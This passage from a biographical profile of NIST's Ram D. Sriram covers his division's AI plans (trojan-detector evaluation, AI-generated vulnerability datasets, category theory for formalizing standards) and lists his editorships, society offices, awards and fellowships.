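The earlier post said the TrojAI project "will let us develop" a way to evaluate trojan detectors, and NIST went on to run the competition. The post also described a repository of coronavirus research for AI experts to search. Sriram and fourteen colleagues wrote a paper about the system behind it, which NIST lists in his biography. By 2026 the division had delivered a test for trojans, but a general method for measuring accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness was still a plan, and Sriram named no finished standard.

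The other plans in the interview apply AI to the division's older work. Okun's team wants an AI system that inserts realistic vulnerabilities into programs, because researchers lack large, good datasets for training and testing bug detectors. The system could produce far more examples than people could insert by hand. But a detector trained on them might learn patterns specific to AI-written bugs and do worse on the bugs human programmers make. Testing the detector on real bugs kept out of its training data would show whether this had happened.

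Sriram also hopes to extend the health record platform, which now handles only HL7, to other fields. A user would supply test cases, and AI would generate the methods for testing whether systems can work together. Someone would have to check those methods, because if the AI misread a specification, its test could fail correct software, and vendors might then change that software to pass.

In the last of these plans, the division was exploring with two standards organizations, ASTM and INCITS, how AI could turn the prose of a standard into formal statements. A program could then check for contradictory requirements before manufacturers had to follow them. For example, one clause might require a device to keep its records for a year while another requires it to erase them after thirty days. Sriram wants to use category theory for the formal statements.

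### Why category theory?

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. Its basic rule is that arrows compose, meaning that an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. A database has the same structure, with each kind of record as an object and each link between records as an arrow.

An invented example shows how this could help to combine data. In a clinic's database every blood test has a link *f* to a patient, and every patient has a link *g* to a regular doctor. Following both links, written *g* ∘ *f*, leads from a test to a doctor. A hospital's database has a direct link *h* from each test to the doctor who ordered it. A programmer who merges the two databases may assume that these are the same doctor, which amounts to the equation

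*g* ∘ *f* = *h*

The equation is false for a patient whose specialist ordered the test. If a merged database doesn't distinguish the family doctor from the doctor who ordered the test, an AI system could wrongly learn that family doctors ordered these tests. If the programmer has to write the equation down, a computer can check it against the records and find the exceptions. A translation from one database to another also has to preserve composition, so that following two links and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then following the translated links.

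In the interview, Sriram began his case for the approach with ontologies, which are shared vocabularies with defined meanings. They reduce the number of translators needed, as a neutral format does for design data. But if a vocabulary is defined loosely in ordinary language, two programs can interpret it differently. He said the formal languages that avoid this are poor at expressing engineering mechanics, while category theory can potentially represent both logic and Newton's laws. Its structures can also be combined, so engineers could build the description of a large system from descriptions of its parts. He also sees category theory as a way to prepare data from many sources for AI systems, which need the data in a form they can reason with.

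He explored the idea with Spencer Breiner and Eswaran Subrahmanian, and said his group "led the field" in applying category theory to systems design and engineering. The group published papers and organized three workshops. It also worked with the oil company Chevron on the early design of wells, where many specialists contribute different information to a decision. It built what Sriram called a "very early proof of concept prototype" with Carnegie Mellon and the Topos Institute.

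The argument is reasonable, but programmers can also check that two links agree in an ordinary database, and Sriram offered no comparison in which category theory saved time or caught errors that other methods missed. The method also depends on someone already knowing that a regular doctor and an ordering doctor are different. DICE had the same difficulty, and the work with ASTM and INCITS is partly an attempt to get around it by having AI extract the concepts from documents people have already written.

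### AI work elsewhere at NIST

NIST's best-known work on AI took place outside Sriram's division. According to Schlenoff, ITL is responsible for the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In 2024 the laboratory's chief AI adviser was Elham Tabassi, whose office was separate from the divisions. Mark Przybocki, chief of the Information Access Division, presented ITL's AI program in March 2026, according to slides from NIST (2026).

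MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The center grew out of NIST's AI Safety Institute in June 2025. In the interview, Sriram did not claim a part in the center's work or in the risk framework, and Schlenoff's talk does not mention him in connection with either.

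The dangers Sriram discussed in the interview and the Director's Corner post were bad data, faulty software and deliberate sabotage. He did not discuss AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) or the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

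## Which journals and societies has he served, and what has he been honored for?

According to NIST's *Ram D. Sriram (Fed)*, Sriram became a founding co-editor of the *International Journal for AI in Engineering*, which later became *Advanced Engineering Informatics*, in 1986, the year he joined MIT. The journal published research on AI programs for engineering work such as design and diagnosis, including Sriram's 1987 paper on ALL-RISE, a part of DESTINY.

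Work of this kind was awkward to publish elsewhere, so engineers probably wanted a journal of their own. Reviewers at a general AI journal looked for methods that worked on many problems, and few could tell whether a program had proposed a sound frame for a tall building. Reviewers at a structural engineering journal could judge the frame but might never have heard of a blackboard architecture. The later title is broader, since "informatics" covers any handling of engineering information.

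He has also been an associate editor of *ACM Computing Surveys*, which publishes long reviews of existing research, and *IEEE Transactions on Computers*, which publishes new research on the design of computer systems. An associate editor typically chooses a paper's reviewers and recommends whether to publish it. NIST lists both posts without dates. NIST also lists him on the advisory boards of two journals closer to his work there, one on computing in engineering and one on sustainable manufacturing.

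### Offices

Sriram spent six years on the executive committee of the Computers in Engineering Division of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), including a term as chair. The division has since added "Information" to its name. It holds a yearly conference and gives awards, including two that Sriram later received.

He co-chaired a group on software productivity, sustainability and quality within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program, through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. He was also a federal representative on the Health IT Advisory Committee, which recommends standards and certification criteria to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the part of the federal health department that runs the certification of electronic record systems.

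In 2021 he chaired the committee at the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that evaluates candidates in computing for IEEE fellow. IEEE's board makes the final decision. In 2023 he sat on the steering committee for the computing section of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the publisher of *Science*.

Sriram was president of the Washington Academy of Sciences in 2024–25, according to the academy's *Board Members* list, although his NIST profile, last updated in September 2025, still calls him president-elect. He succeeded Mahesh Mani, who had worked on Sriram's sustainable manufacturing program, and Matthew Humbard followed him. The academy, which dates from 1898, publishes a journal and gives awards to scientists, engineers and teachers in the Washington area.

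It is less clear whether he is still on the board of the Washington Academy of Sciences. The academy's *Board Members* for 2026–27 lists Vijay Kowtha as president and omits Sriram, but a photo caption in *The New Academy Awardees!* (2026), also from the academy, includes him among the elected members for the same term. At the academy's banquet in May 2026, he introduced Tim Finin, who won its career award in computer science.

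### Election and prizes

A fellowship is a senior grade of membership in a society. The society can elect many fellows in one year if they all meet its standard, and they normally keep the title. A prize usually has one winner, so the judges must compare the candidates.

Peers make the choice in both cases. According to NIST, colleagues nominate ASME fellows, a review committee selects them, and a committee of past presidents gives final approval. The rules for ASME's Design Automation Award, which Sriram won in 2011, let any member nominate a candidate. The panel has five members, including two past winners, and at least four members must agree to meet the 75% threshold. Panelists may not vote on candidates they nominated or recommended.

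IEEE limits each year's new fellows to 0.1% of its voting members, according to the IEEE Systems Council's *IEEE Fellows*. Fellows make up 1% of the nearly 110,000 members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), ACM (2024) reported. These are demanding standards, but candidates generally have to belong to the society first. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), for example, chooses its fellows from nominated members, according to DeRoche's *INCOSE Announces New Fellows for 2021* (2021). A long list of fellowships therefore also reflects how many societies an engineer has joined.

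Sriram is an honorary member of the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), an honor reserved for people outside the institute. According to NIST's profile of him, it is the highest honor IISE gives a nonmember, but NIST's *Ram D. Sriram Receives Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineering Honorary Member* (2024) makes an exception for the Frank and Lillian Gilbreth award. Earlier honorary members include the computer scientist Grace Hopper and President Herbert Hoover.

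Some of Sriram's prizes came from people he had worked with. The executive committee of his old ASME division picks the winner of ASME's Distinguished Service Award, which is reasonable for a service award because the people who run a division know who did the work. The division's chair appoints the committee for ASME's Lifetime Achievement Award, which is supposed to reward influence on the whole field, so the connection there is a mild reason for caution. However, the committee also considers publications and testimonials from industry and universities, and the division gives no award in some years. Pradeep Khosla, who had advised Sriram to move to NIST, won the award before him. The Design Automation Award came from a different ASME division.

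The table gives the reason for each award, in the society's own terms where it has published them. For the ASME awards, those terms are each award's general criteria rather than citations written for Sriram.

| Year | Award | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Presidential Young Investigator Award, National Science Foundation | No individual reason listed; the program funded the research of promising young faculty | NIST |
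| 2011 | Design Automation Award, ASME | Sustained contribution to research in design automation | ASME |
| 2014 | Distinguished Service Award, ASME | Dedicated service to the computing division | ASME |
| 2015 | Distinguished Career in Engineering Sciences Award, Washington Academy of Sciences | None listed beyond the title | NIST |
| 2016 | Lifetime Achievement Award, ASME | Significant impact on the use of computers in engineering practice or education | ASME |
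| 2018 | Lt. Col. Christopher K. Raible Distinguished Public Service Award, Carnegie Mellon's civil and environmental engineering department | None listed beyond the title | ONC |
| 2021 | Distinguished Alumni Award, IIT Madras | None listed | NIST |
| 2023 | Lifetime Achievement Award, IEEE Reliability Society | Leadership in standards, measurements and techniques for reliable and trustworthy software | IEEE's citation, discussed below |
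| 2023 | Honorary membership, IISE | Professional eminence outside the institute's membership | NIST |
| 2024 | PLM Pioneer Award, International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) | None listed; PLM is product lifecycle management | NIST |
| 2025 | Big Data Security Pioneer Award, IEEE | None listed | NIST |

### The fellowships

Seven of his ten fellowships have both a known year and a stated reason:

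- ASME made him a fellow in 2007 for leadership in bringing new information technology into engineering, and for pioneering the use of AI in design. The notice from NIST singled out DICE as one of the first attempts at tools for engineers to collaborate by computer.
- AAAS elected him in November 2009 for contributions to engineering design automation. NIST's *MSID Highlights 12_01_09* (2010) has him as a "2010 Fellow", presumably because the ceremony was in February 2010.
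- IEEE's fellowship took effect on January 1, 2017. It was for leadership in developing computational tools for health care organizations, according to NIST's *Ram Sriram Named IEEE Fellow* (2017).
- The Solid Modeling Association chose him in 2020. It covers the representation of three-dimensional objects in computers, and it looks for distinguished research and support of the association. NIST's *Ram Sriram selected as Solid Modeling Association (SMA) Fellow* (2020) credits his MIT team with pioneering the combination of solid models and qualitative reasoning, which works without exact numbers.
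- INCOSE elected him in 2021 "for advancing theory, practice, and computational tools for design of complex engineered systems", in the words of INCOSE's list of fellows.
- The American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE) elected him in 2022. The reason was his contribution to federal research and programs in health IT, according to NIST's *Dr. Ram D. Sriram Elected to the 2022 Class of the AIMBE* (2022).
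- ACM put him in its 2023 class, which it announced in January 2024, for building "innovative computational tools and automation techniques in engineering and health care".

Older lists of his fellowships narrow down when he received the other three. In 2012, NIST listed him as a fellow only of ASME and AAAS. The list included the Washington Academy of Sciences by May 2020 and the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association by February 2022. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British society, appears only in the profile updated in 2025.

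ACM made Sriram a Distinguished Member in 2018 for "outstanding scientific contributions to computing", according to NIST's *Ram D. Sriram Selected as ACM Distinguished Member* (2018), and later promoted him to fellow. The Washington Academy's page for 2024–25 still listed him as a Distinguished Member. At most 10% of members hold that grade, and ACM expects fellows to be in the top 1%. The 68 fellows in Sriram's class included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who are known for their work on neural networks.

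### What the honors reward

Sriram has been honored more for design software than for anything else. It is the main reason for his ASME, AAAS and INCOSE fellowships, and it fits his 2011 and 2016 ASME prizes. IIT Madras attributes the 2011 prize to his work on computer-supported collaborative design, a description that matches DICE. NIST also began its case for his solid modeling fellowship with DICE, twenty-six years after he left MIT.

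None of the stated reasons for his honors is about manufacturing standards alone, though NIST mentioned the standards as part of the case for his ASME and solid modeling fellowships. The PLM Pioneer Award probably comes closest, since product lifecycle management means handling a product's data from design to disposal, which was the purpose of the product models. EasyChair's *PLM 2024* describes the subject of IFIP's July 2024 PLM conference in Bangkok as the creation, management and sharing of product and process data.

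Sriram's IEEE and AIMBE fellowships are for health IT, and his ACM fellowship is partly for it. He received all three after taking over the division. Robert Snelick, who led the platform for testing health records, won a Federal 100 Award for his work on health care standards, according to NIST. Sriram received the fellowships at least as much for his leadership as for his own programming, and the IEEE citation uses the word "leadership".

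Only the IEEE Reliability Society's award is explicitly for software reliability. NIST wrote in *Ram Sriram receives 2023 IEEE Reliability Society Lifetime Achievement Award* (2024) that "Ram owes this award to the contributions of his division." This is unusually frank for a congratulatory notice, and it fits how the division worked, since other people ran most of its projects.

The 2014 ASME award is for service, and Carnegie Mellon's is too, judging by its name. The honors from IIT Madras, the Washington Academy and IISE seem to recognize his whole career. The Big Data Security award is the hardest to connect to his work. A companion prize goes to researchers with more than ten years of outstanding work on the security and privacy of large data collections, according to SoS-VO's *Prof. Dan Lin (VU) receives IEEE Big Data Security Senior Research Award*. Sriram's division worked on software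 security, which is a different subject.

AI appears in the stated reasons for only one of Sriram's honors, the 2007 ASME fellowship, where it refers to the knowledge-based design programs of the 1980s. None of the citations include work on measuring AI systems. He is a senior member, but not a fellow, of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers.
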